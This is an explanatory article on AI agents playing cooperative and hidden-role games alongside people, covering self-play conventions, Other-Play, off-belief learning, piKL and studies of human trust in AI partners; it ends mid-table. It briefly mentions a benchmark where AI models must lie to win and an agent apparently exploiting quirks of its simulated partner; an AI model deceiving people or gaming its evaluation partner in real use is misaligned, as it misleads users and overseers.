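# Mixed human and AI populations in strategic games and what they reveal about trust

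## The games, the players and the meaning of trust

In a strategic game, a player's best move depends on what the other players do. AI research long concentrated on contests between two opponents, such as chess and Go, where the machine only had to win. Over the past decade, researchers have also put AI agents into games where players need others' cooperation to do well, and have had people play alongside them. A group that includes both people and AI agents is a mixed population. Researchers have run such experiments with the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy, the party games Avalon and Mafia, and various bargaining games. In each of these games, a player must eventually decide whether to depend on someone who could let them down.

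Three questions about the AI agents recur in this research. The first is whether they adapted to human conventions. A convention is a shared way of acting or signalling that works because the players expect it of each other, though another would have worked as well. The second is whether they kept their commitments, meaning that they took the actions they had told another player they would take. The third is whether they deceived, meaning that they caused false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. Researchers disagree about whether deception also requires intention. Much of the wider interest is in alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including where no one checks. Judging how far behaviour in a game is evidence of alignment is a separate and harder problem.

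### Three kinds of game

In a common-interest game, all players share one score, so nobody gains by cheating and the main danger is misunderstanding. In a mixed-motive game, players gain from cooperating but also compete, so a partner may understand an agreement and still break it. In a hidden-role game, or social deduction game, some players secretly work against the rest, so the others do not know who their partners are.

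Hanabi is a common-interest game in which two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Players see every hand except their own. On a turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all the matching cards in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared information tokens, and each discard restores one. Playing a card that does not fit its stack loses the group one of its three lives, and losing the third ends the game with a score of zero. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and number of all 25 cards that the stacks need. So players read more into a hint than its literal content. If a teammate points out a single red card, the most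 likely reason is that the card fits now, and even beginners will play it on that assumption. They are then relying on the teammate to have given the hint for that reason.

Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game for seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and whoever controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across the sea or support another unit, including another player's. Two sides with equal support usually block each other. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that players therefore rarely make progress against others on their own and have to negotiate, though no agreement is binding. A player who attacks relying on a promise of support learns whether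 the ally kept it only after all the orders are in. The seven compete for shares of a fixed total, so peace gains them nothing as a group, but two of them can do well together at the expense of the other five. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) observe in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that alliances fall apart because only individuals can win. In no-press Diplomacy, a variant of the game, players submit orders without talking.

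Avalon is a hidden-role game. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-player version in which three players form the Resistance and two are Spies, who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows every role. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose success or failure, and the mission fails if any of them chooses failure. Everyone learns how many chose failure but not who. The Spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, unless a Spy with the role of Assassin then correctly identifies Merlin. Approving a team means depending on everyone in it, and Merlin has to guide the others without showing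 how much Merlin knows.

In Mafia, also played as Werewolf, a minority of players are mafia and know all the roles, while the rest are bystanders and know only their own. Everyone talks and votes one player out each day, and the mafia eliminate a bystander each night. The bystanders win by voting out all the mafia, and the mafia win by outnumbering the bystanders (in some versions, by equalling them). Bystanders have to work out who is mafia almost entirely from what players say and how they vote, and a bystander who votes with a persuasive accuser may be helping the mafia.

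### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude of one party towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the party being trusted. In a game, trust means making oneself vulnerable to another player because one expects that player not to exploit it. Trustworthiness is the property that makes this expectation correct, and either can occur without the other.

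The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by arguing that trust can be betrayed, because it counts on the other's goodwill. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but when a clock fails, its owner is disappointed, and it would be odd to feel betrayed. Some philosophers do not make this distinction. On risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, whatever their reasons for acting.

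The definition of trust used for games is closer to risk assessment. It concerns what the other player will do and leaves out goodwill, which is convenient with AI agents because the other players cannot inspect their motives or establish that they have any. Relying on an agent still differs from relying on an alarm clock, which has no score to raise by failing to ring. In Diplomacy, when an ally leaves a border undefended, an agent has a move that would raise its own score at the ally's expense. An ally who relies on the agent is betting that it will not choose that move.

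The encyclopedia also lists competence and willingness as separate qualities that a trusting party relies on. In Hanabi, trust depends almost entirely on competence. In Diplomacy it depends on both, so it can be hard to tell whether a player who broke a promise betrayed an ally or made a mistake. The more closely one party monitors the other, the less trust is involved. Because orders in Diplomacy are simultaneous and mission choices in Avalon are secret, players can't check on each other in time.

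How much confidence trust requires depends on the stakes. Suppose a player has 10 points and can keep them or hand them to a second player, who returns 15 if honest and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the second player is honest, handing the points over returns 15p on average. Keeping them guarantees 10, so handing them over is the better choice only if p exceeds 10/15, or two thirds. *On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) restates the general condition given by the sociologist James Coleman: trust is worthwhile when p/(1 − p) > L/G, where L is the loss if the other player proves untrustworthy and G is the gain if they prove trustworthy. Here L is 10 and G is 5, so the odds of honesty must be better than two to one. If an honest partner returned 30 points, a probability above one third would be enough.

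So a player who keeps the points may still think there is, say, a 60 percent chance that the partner is honest. A player who hands them over has shown a belief about the partner, but that belief may be wrong. The condition also does not specify where p comes from. In the economist David Kreps's trust game, the second player gains by abusing trust if the two meet only once, so a first player who expects this will not trust at all. If the chance of further rounds is high enough, a reputation for honesty becomes worth having. Someone who meets an unfamiliar AI agent for the first time has no such history to go on, and will probably rely on what they would expect of a person.

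### The AI players

The simplest AI players follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. The others learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial, shifting it towards actions that brought more reward. In self-play, the agent trains by playing against or with copies of itself and needs no human games. An imitating agent learns from records of human games to predict what a person would do in a given position. The 2022 study *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* attributes most earlier successes in no-press Diplomacy to imitation.

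Language models are trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. To play Mafia, a model receives the conversation so far and writes the next message or casts a vote. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) used a small model with 8 billion parameters. Newer models are much stronger at this kind of game, at least when they play each other. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 all-AI games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Mafia, with copies of one model on the good team and copies of another on the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, finished about 430 rating points above Claude Opus 4.6, from February, which corresponds to winning 92 percent of the games between them. Findings about what language models cannot do in these games may therefore become outdated quickly.

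Some systems combine these methods. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, joins a language model to a planner that draws on both human records and self-play. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), He, Li and colleagues further trained a 4-billion-parameter language model, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of three social games. In all-AI play, its win rate against a much stronger model rose from 33 to 81 percent. A language model can also be a reinforcement learner, and for questions of trust, knowing whose behaviour an agent has learned from is often more useful than knowing which type of agent it is.

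### Where practice against oneself is enough

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. There is a good argument that self-play is sufficient training for such games. If self-play converges, it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Call the first player's average result at the equilibrium v. The second player's equilibrium policy already keeps that result as low as possible, so if the second player switches to any other policy, the first still averages at least v. This holds whether the opponent is a copy of the first player, a champion or an unconventional beginner. A game may have several equilibria, but Bard and colleagues note that they are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, so it does no harm if the two players have learned different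 ones. In a balanced game v is an even result, so an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average.

The argument fails once players need each other, because a partner who departs from the equilibrium may leave both players worse off. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and each works among drivers who share it. A driver who had practised only with copies of itself would have settled on one side but could not know which side strangers use. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) warn in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that self-play can produce such highly specialised conventions, which do not carry over to new partners.

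In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. They tested the seven-player game with only AI players, using agents built on human records to stand in for people. One of these agents did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also underperformed against six of them. The map and the rules of movement were the same as in the two-player version, so weak tactics are an unlikely explanation. The two kinds of agent seem instead to have settled into different and incompatible ways of playing.

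Self-play can produce agents that play well with people, even though it doesn't guarantee this. DeepRole, the Avalon agent that Serrino and colleagues built, trained only by self-play, and it outperformed human players on a public website as both a teammate and an opponent. One possible reason is that its version of Avalon has no conversation, only proposals, votes and mission choices, which leaves less room for private conventions than Diplomacy, where a player often has more than 10^20 legal actions on a turn. This explanation is a guess, and results from one agent are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

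### What changes when people join

All-AI games are easy to repeat, and researchers usually use agents' scores with artificial partners to estimate how well they would do with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that the accuracy of this estimate has rarely been tested directly. Games that mix people and AI agents can test it, but the proportions matter. Eckhaus and colleagues placed one language-model agent in each of 21 Mafia games of 7 to 12 players, and the people knew that an AI was present but not which player it was. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) put one person among seven language models in Werewolf. The second design is a weaker test of whether AI agents adapt, because the person is the outsider,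 whereas in the first the agent has to fit in with human habits.

A study of Hanabi measured what all-AI games can miss. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) computed the probability that each card played would fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints, and compared the average with the actual failure rate. Pairs of people, mostly from an online community that publishes its conventions, failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal evidence predicted. People with AI partners failed 16.4 points less often. In all-AI games the difference was −0.6 points. The agents in those games were simple rule-based programs that mostly played cards already certain to fit, so the last figure does not show how AI agents in general would play. But someone who watched only those games would have seen no sign of the unspoken information that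 people were using.

The games with people also show that people can trust partners about equally even when one is less trustworthy. In each game a random draw paired the person with one of three rule-based agents, and nearly half of the participants met more than one of them. People seem to have taken about the same risk with each agent, playing cards that on the literal evidence should have failed 38 to 41 percent of the time. Their actual failure rate was 14.4 percent with the best partner and 34.4 percent with the worst, an agent named Outer. Two participants made over half of the human plays, so the result calls for some caution, but the contrast with Outer also held within participants. Outer could gain nothing by misleading anyone, since both players shared one score. It gave informative hints, but unlike the other two agents it did not choose them by reasoning about intent, and people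 apparently kept reading an intention into them.

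## Conventions: why practice with copies of itself makes an AI a poor partner for people

A common habit is a convention if each player does best to follow it as long as the others do, and if another habit would have worked as well had everyone expected it instead. Checking the mirror before overtaking is common but is not a convention, because it is sensible whatever other drivers do.

Unlike an agreement, a convention can exist without communication. Most drivers never discussed with one another which side of the road to use. Players can also set up a convention by agreement, as Hanabi players on the website hanab.live did with their H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that members learn and combine. But an agreement can require someone to act against their own interest, as alliances in Diplomacy often do, which gives that player a reason to break it. Nobody gains by departing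 alone from a convention, so when one fails, the likely cause is that somebody did not know it.

Conventions also differ from optimal play. Some moves in Hanabi are bad with almost any partner, such as discarding a 5 that a stack still needs, since each colour has only one. But the rules do not specify what a player should infer from a hint beyond its literal content. Two pairs of players can use contradictory codes and both average 24 points out of 25.

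In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) call the literal content of a hint "grounded information", which is true whoever the partner is. Anything else a player infers from the hint depends on a shared convention. If the partner does not share it, acting on the inference can lose the team a life in the game.

### How self-play produces private codes

At the start of training, an agent acts almost at random, and its copies have the same accidental habits. Suppose they play their leftmost card slightly more often after a hint of blue, and this sometimes scores a point. Reinforcement learning then strengthens both the hinting and the playing, because one policy controls both seats. Eventually "blue" means "play your leftmost card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives this convention as an example of the tricks self-play agents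 learn. The code is efficient because it can get a card of any colour played, but another training run that starts with different habits will probably produce a different code.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect in all-AI games for their paper on Other-Play. They used twelve agents trained by the same self-play method, which differed only in network design and random starting point. Each agent averaged about 24 points with a copy of itself, but the average fell to 2.5 when the researchers paired the agents with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain colour to make its partner discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

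Neither agent in that pair was weak. They lacked one particular competence, which was knowing what the other would take a hint to mean.

### The lever game and Other-Play

Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they choose different levers, they score nothing. The levers have no names or positions that both players could refer to, so the nine are indistinguishable in advance.

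A self-play agent settles by chance on one of the nine levers where two matching copies earn 1 point, rather than on the tenth, where they earn only 0.9. If it meets a self-play agent from a separate training run, the two match with probability 1/9 and earn 0.11 points on average. Two players who both chose the tenth lever would earn 0.9 every time, about eight times as much. The tenth is the only lever that each player can single out from the payoffs alone. Choosing it would be better than guessing among the other nine even if a match there earned only 0.2 points, or anything else above 1/9.

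This argument assumes that the partner reasons the same way. A player who chooses the tenth lever gets nothing when paired with a self-play agent. People facing a real row of levers would probably beat 1/9 without this reasoning, because both might choose the leftmost. Hu and colleagues rule out such cues to study what they call zero-shot coordination, in which partners who trained separately meet for the first time and have only the structure of the game in common.

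Other-Play turns the argument into a training method. Let J be the average score, and let π¹ and π² be the policies of the two players. Self-play searches for the policies that maximise J(π¹, π²). Other-Play maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers. An agent that always chooses lever 3 meets a partner whose lever 3 has become any of the nine, so it scores 1/9. The 0.9 lever has no equal to change places with, so an agent that chooses it scores 0.9 under every relabelling.

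In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways. The numbers are not interchangeable, because every stack runs from 1 to 5. During Other-Play training, each player sees the colours under its own random relabelling, so a hint that one gives as blue may reach the other as red, and a code that depends on blue stops working. Codes that treat all colours alike can still work. For example, one Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to make its partner play the fifth card.

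In all-AI games, Other-Play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.5 to 15.3. Adding an extra training task, predicting which cards are playable, raised the average to 22.1. Agents paired with copies of themselves still scored about 24, so giving up their colour codes lost them almost no points.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and the researchers told them nothing about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 percent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 percent with the self-play agent, but kept their points when this happened, so the scores look better than they would under the usual rule. When the two agents were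 compared on the same shuffles of the deck, the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of 20 and tied on two.

The experiment was small, with 40 games and one agent of each type, but a difference this one-sided is unlikely to be chance. The experiment also shows how misleading tests with only AI players can be. The self-play agent averaged 21 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but less than half that with people.

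### Learning without conventions

Other-Play removes only the codes that depend on interchangeable labels. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts with no conventions. In training, the agent interprets all past moves as if a player had chosen them at random, so it learns from a green hint only that the card is green. But it also assumes that both players will play well from now on, so it still has a reason to give hints that a sensible partner can use.

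In a small game from the same paper, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light, which has no fixed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small reward. Self-play pairs use the light as a code and earn 10. When Alice and Bob come from different training runs, about half of the pairs disagree on whether the light means cat or dog, so the average is roughly zero. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and earn 10 − 5 = 5, whether their partner comes from the same training run or a different one.

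For a given way of interpreting past moves, the method has a single solution, so separate training runs should all arrive at the same policy, and in Hanabi they nearly did. Agents averaged 20.9 points both with their own copies and with agents from other runs. This score also estimates how well two players can do without any conventions. The researchers then repeated the training, with each new agent interpreting past moves as those of the previous agent instead of a random player. Under this interpretation, a hint suggests that the partner had something useful to share. After four rounds, agents from separate runs averaged 23.8 points together.

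*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes coordination between separately trained agents as a step towards coordination with people. Coordinating with other agents is still well short of coordinating with people. Hu and colleagues tested their off-belief agents with a program that imitates human players, not with people. The fourth-round agents averaged 16.8 points with it, far more than the Other-Play agents (8.6) or the self-play agents (less than 1), but still 7 points less than the off-belief agents scored among themselves.

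### Staying close to human play

The other remedy is to learn the conventions that people already have. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow local custom rather than a solution of its own. The obvious method is to imitate people, but in games that require planning ahead, imitating agents tend to play worse than the people they learned from. An agent that plans without restriction is stronger, but its play becomes less like that of people.

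Their method, piKL, combines the two. The agent chooses a policy π that maximises

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected value of the policy π in the game, and τ is the imitation policy, which gives the probability that a person would take each action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of π(a) · ln(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the agent puts more weight on actions that people rarely take. A larger λ penalizes such departures more heavily.

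If the other players' policies are fixed, each action a has a fixed value u(a), and the best policy has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing, so u(a) − λ · ln(π(a)/τ(a)) has to be the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

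Suppose people choose action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent of the time, and that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. At λ = 1, the weight of A is 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and the weight of B is 0.1 × e¹ ≈ 0.27. Dividing each by their sum gives 77 percent for A and 23 percent for B, so the agent chooses B about twice as often as people do but still usually chooses A. At λ = 0.2, the weight of B is 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8, and the agent chooses B 94 percent of the time. The two actions are equally likely at a λ of about 0.46. If people never chose B, its weight would be zero at any λ, however good the action was.

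In a real game, the value of each action depends on what the other players choose. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation many times, adjusting each player's policy to the others'. This gives the agent both a policy for itself and a prediction of what people will do. Bakhtin and colleagues later used piKL for both purposes in Cicero.

In all-AI games of no-press Diplomacy, a small penalty raised the agent's score slightly. Jacob and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of the imitation policy. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it predicted people better than an agent that planned with no penalty and scored slightly higher. A plausible reason is that an agent surrounded by human-like players benefits from expecting human-like moves.

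### Human-regularised agents in Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hu, Wu and colleagues applied the idea to two-player Hanabi and tested the result with people. They first trained an imitation policy on about 240,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. They then used piKL with a range of λ values to simulate games by players of different strengths, and trained a better model of human play on those games. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train an agent, piKL3, to play well with that model, while penalising moves that people seldom make. Before each move, piKL3 also simulated the consequences of its options to avoid serious mistakes in positions unlike any from training.

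For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a simpler agent, with no penalty, to play as well as possible with the plain imitation policy. It averaged 23.2 points with that policy, while two copies of the policy average only 19.7 together. They suspect the simpler agent learned to exploit quirks of the imitation that real people do not share.

In the first experiment, 56 volunteers of mixed ability each played with piKL3, with the simpler agent and with a human expert who had at least 500 hours of experience. The order was random, all usernames were disguised, and nobody could chat. The usual scoring rule applied. These are the average scores, with the volunteers' own descriptions of their skill:

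| Volunteers | With a human expert | With the simpler agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The paper concludes that piKL3 did better than human experts as a partner for strangers. The evidence for this is not strong, because the gap of 2.6 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two sets of games are treated as independent. The last row shows the most striking result. Two experts who had never met averaged 23.1 points together, and neither agent came close to this. The experts did so well because enthusiasts have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and can quickly tell which one a partner is using. Knowing these conventions apparently helped the same experts little with a beginner, and may have done harm if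 they read meanings into hints that the beginner had not intended.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and received 60 cents per point. With piKL3, they averaged 22.2 points over 113 games and reached the full 25 points in 32 percent of them. With the simpler agent, they averaged 21.2 points over 111 games and reached 25 in 23 percent. Neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097 for the scores and 0.058 for perfect games). So the two experiments give good evidence that agents trained on human games can be useful partners for people, but only suggestive evidence that the penalty for unusual moves makes them more useful.

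### The same problem in Diplomacy without messages

No-press Diplomacy has conventions too, even though the players cannot talk. Support for an ally's attack counts only if it matches the ally's move exactly. If two allies could attack through either of two provinces, both plans may be good, but, as in the lever game, each works only if both players choose it.

DORA, the self-play agent that Bakhtin and colleagues built, beat top human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs an ally. In the seven-player game, an equal share of the score is 1/7, or 14.3 percent. When the researchers trained DORA twice and put one of the resulting agents among six copies of the other, it scored between 3 and 8 percent, so its way of cooperating did not carry over even to an agent trained by the same method.

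*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* tested DORA in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, ranging from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. Four agents, including DORA, played 50 games each. The people knew an agent was present but not which player it was, and the organisers paid them by the hour so that they had no financial reason to collude. DORA's average score was 13 percent, which placed it 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games.

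DORA did about as well as the six people in its games, who averaged 14.5 percent each. But three expert players who reviewed games without knowing which agent was which said that it picked fights on too many sides and failed to cooperate with its neighbours. In one game it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. One expert thought it did not account for people holding grudges.

Two versions of the agent Diplodocus led the tournament, with averages of 27 and 26 percent. Diplodocus also learned by playing against itself, but with the piKL penalty at every step, so its simulated opponents kept playing somewhat like people. When it predicted the other players' moves, it assumed a mixture of λ values, some high enough to keep the predictions close to human habits. For its own moves it used a very low λ, so it could choose a stronger action when it found one.

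No human who played at least five games had a higher average, but the best of them scored 25 percent, and the margins of error were about 4 to 6 points. The paper says the result does not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The result also does not clearly separate Diplodocus from a third agent, which had learned the best response to an imitation of human play and averaged 23 percent. The clearest difference is between DORA and the three agents that had learned from human games.

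Starting from human data does not seem to be enough on its own. In all-AI games against a varied set of opponents, an agent that started from human data and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15 percent, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28 and 29 percent. The unpenalised agent moved further from human play as training went on. This makes sense if conventions are arbitrary, because the rules don't reward keeping human conventions when every other player is a copy drifting in the same direction.

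### Standard test partners

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and different research groups recruit different people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built artificial Hanabi partners meant to stand in for people, which they describe in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). They trained an imitation policy on about 101,000 two-player and 47,000 three-player games from hanab.live, all by players who used the H-Group conventions. They then improved it by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, much as in piKL. The two-player versions choose the same move as the human player 63 percent of the time.

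Researchers who enter the challenge can train on only 3,079 published games. They do not receive the test partners themselves. Their agent connects to a server and plays 1,000 games, once, which prevents them from tuning it to the partners' quirks. The table gives average scores from the first round, all of them from all-AI games:

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth round | 21.0 | not tested |
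| Best response to an imitation policy | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation, then self-play with a penalty | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions explained | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Imitation only | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| The test partners with each other | 22.8 | 20.9 |

Off-belief learning, which uses no human games, did best with two players. Human data can still be valuable. When Dizdarević and colleagues trained a best-response agent with an imitation policy based on the full two-player collection, it averaged 22.6, almost as much as the test partners did with each other. The agent had an advantage because it learned from the same games as those partners. Still, the comparison suggests that the published sample is too small for current methods, and that with little data it is safer to assume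 few conventions than to learn them badly.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training in Hanabi. It received each position as text and chose a move. Adding a description of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, but at least half of those games still ended with all lives lost. With three players, it had the highest average score of the agents limited to the published data, though the researchers ran only 100 games with it because of the cost. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are little guide to what language models can do now. They still show that a player can have a written description of a convention and fail to use it reliably.

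These scores indicate how well an agent would play with people only to the extent that the test partners play like people. Dizdarević and colleagues compared the partners with records of human games and found similar habits, such as how often players give hints and how much they know about the cards they play. They call games with real people the ultimate validation and leave them to future work. The partners also represent one community with unusually explicit conventions, so an agent that plays well with them might still confuse members of a board game club.

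### Who adapts to whom

In almost all of these experiments, the agent adapts before it meets any partner. It learns the average habits of many players, or learns to do without habits, then uses the same policy with every partner. That policy can respond to what happens during a game, but the agent remembers nothing from one game to the next. The challenge has the same structure. Its test partners keep a fixed policy, on the reasoning that people's behaviour is hard to change and the AI should fit in with it.

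Human players can adapt between games. In the repeated games with Hanabi experts, each person played up to ten games with each agent, knew which agent it was and had money at stake. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3, about 3 points more than self-described experts had earlier scored with it in single games. The groups were different and the earlier sample was only 14 games, so the comparison doesn't measure learning. But if anyone learned from game to game, it was the experts, so part of a good score may come from a person working out what a machine's hints mean.

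People do not always make that adjustment. In Fukushima and colleagues' Hanabi study, participants apparently kept applying human conventions to Outer, the agent whose hints did not carry the usual intentions. This mistake does not arise with an agent that has learned those conventions, at least when its partner belongs to the community it learned from.

Hu and colleagues note in *Off-Belief Learning* that people often adapt to a new partner and introduce conventions in the middle of a game, which their method cannot do. Their 2022 paper suggests a step in that direction, an agent whose model of human play adjusts to each individual over repeated games. Diplodocus would have benefited from something similar. One expert reviewer noticed that when a neighbour declined an alliance, the stronger version often kept proposing the same one instead of looking for another ally.

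## Whether people trust the AI partners that score well

An agent can help someone score well at Hanabi and still be a partner that person would rather not play with again. The experiments on conventions judged agents mostly by the team's score. To find out whether people trust an agent, researchers have either asked them about their trust, usually with a questionnaire, or measured their actual reliance by looking at how much they risk on the agent's hints.

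High scores, stated trust and reliance don't always occur together. A team may score well because the agent plays its own cards sensibly, even if the person ignores all its hints. A person may also say they distrust an agent but still act on its hints because they have no better information.

Reliance is the hardest of these to measure, because it requires knowing what the person would have done without the partner. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses a team quiz in which the human players agree on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The players then give a final answer, and any change from their first answer shows how far they relied on the AI. In one round, the players had correctly answered nitrogen before one system suggested carbon with 93 percent confidence and the other suggested nitrogen with 87 percent.

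Hanabi has no such "before" answer. The nearest substitute is Fukushima and colleagues' calculation of how likely a card is to fail, based on the literal evidence alone. When two people played together, the card that looked safest on that evidence would have failed 15.6 percent of the time, but the cards they chose failed only 5.3 percent. They were evidently relying on more than the literal hints, and they were right to do so.

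### Equal scores, unequal trust

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues recruited 29 adults to play with two agents, a learned Other-Play agent and a rule-based agent called SmartBot. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

After a practice game, each person played three games with one agent and three with the other. The order varied, and nobody knew which agent was which. Participants rated a list of statements on a seven-point scale after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

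The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). This gives no reason to think SmartBot was better, though with so few people and uncontrolled decks, it doesn't prove that the two were equally good. Yet in the final comparison, people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. They also thought it was the more reliable partner and the better Hanabi player. They were split only on mental workload, and their comments suggest that playing with the Other-Play agent was sometimes easy because they had given up on working with it.

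Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 with the Other-Play agent, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. Over three games with each agent, they totaled 57, 68 and 70 points with the Other-Play agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. Scores generally rose with practice, but two of the three played with the Other-Play agent first, so practice can't explain why those two scored higher with it.

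The study is good evidence that people trusted the Other-Play agent less than SmartBot, and weaker evidence that they distrusted it outright. A clear difference in trust appeared only when people had to compare the two. In the ratings after each game, responses to the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly by agent or by experience. Where experience did make a difference to those ratings, the 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the 10 less experienced players did, and the less experienced players rated the two agents about the same. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the study, therefore overstates the result when it reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent.

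The ratings also differed from the score. People's ratings of how well the team was playing had a small correlation with the score (0.275), and their ratings of how well the agent was playing had no significant correlation with it.

### Which traits of an agent predict preference

Two agents are too few to show what people object to. In a larger experiment, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) first measured the traits of a range of Hanabi agents without human players, then had 241 participants play with the agents and rate them. The final game score predicted people's preferences less well than some of those traits did.

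The better predictors of people's ratings were the diversity of an agent's actions, how well it played with other AI agents, and how often it made dominated moves. A move is dominated if another available move is at least as good in every case and better in some. In Hanabi, these are moves that needlessly throw away a playable card or lose a life, and people gave lower ratings to agents that made them. Since play with other AI agents was one of the better predictors, all-AI tests may reveal something about which agents people will like, even when they are a poor guide to the score people will get.

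These are all correlations, so they do not show that training an agent to make fewer dominated moves, for example, would make people trust it.

### Ratings of people and agents on the same scale

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires that work for both human and AI partners, so the two can be compared. One measures perceived cooperativity, meaning how capable and cooperative the partner seemed during a particular task. The other measures the sense of having been a team, with separate parts for the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution.

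In their Hanabi study, 94 students each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent called Piers and two with a learned agent called Rainbow. Participants found out whether a partner was a person or an AI agent only after playing both games with it, but before rating it. Knowing this could not have affected how they played, though it could have affected the ratings. These are the averages, on a scale from 1 to 6:

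| Rating | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
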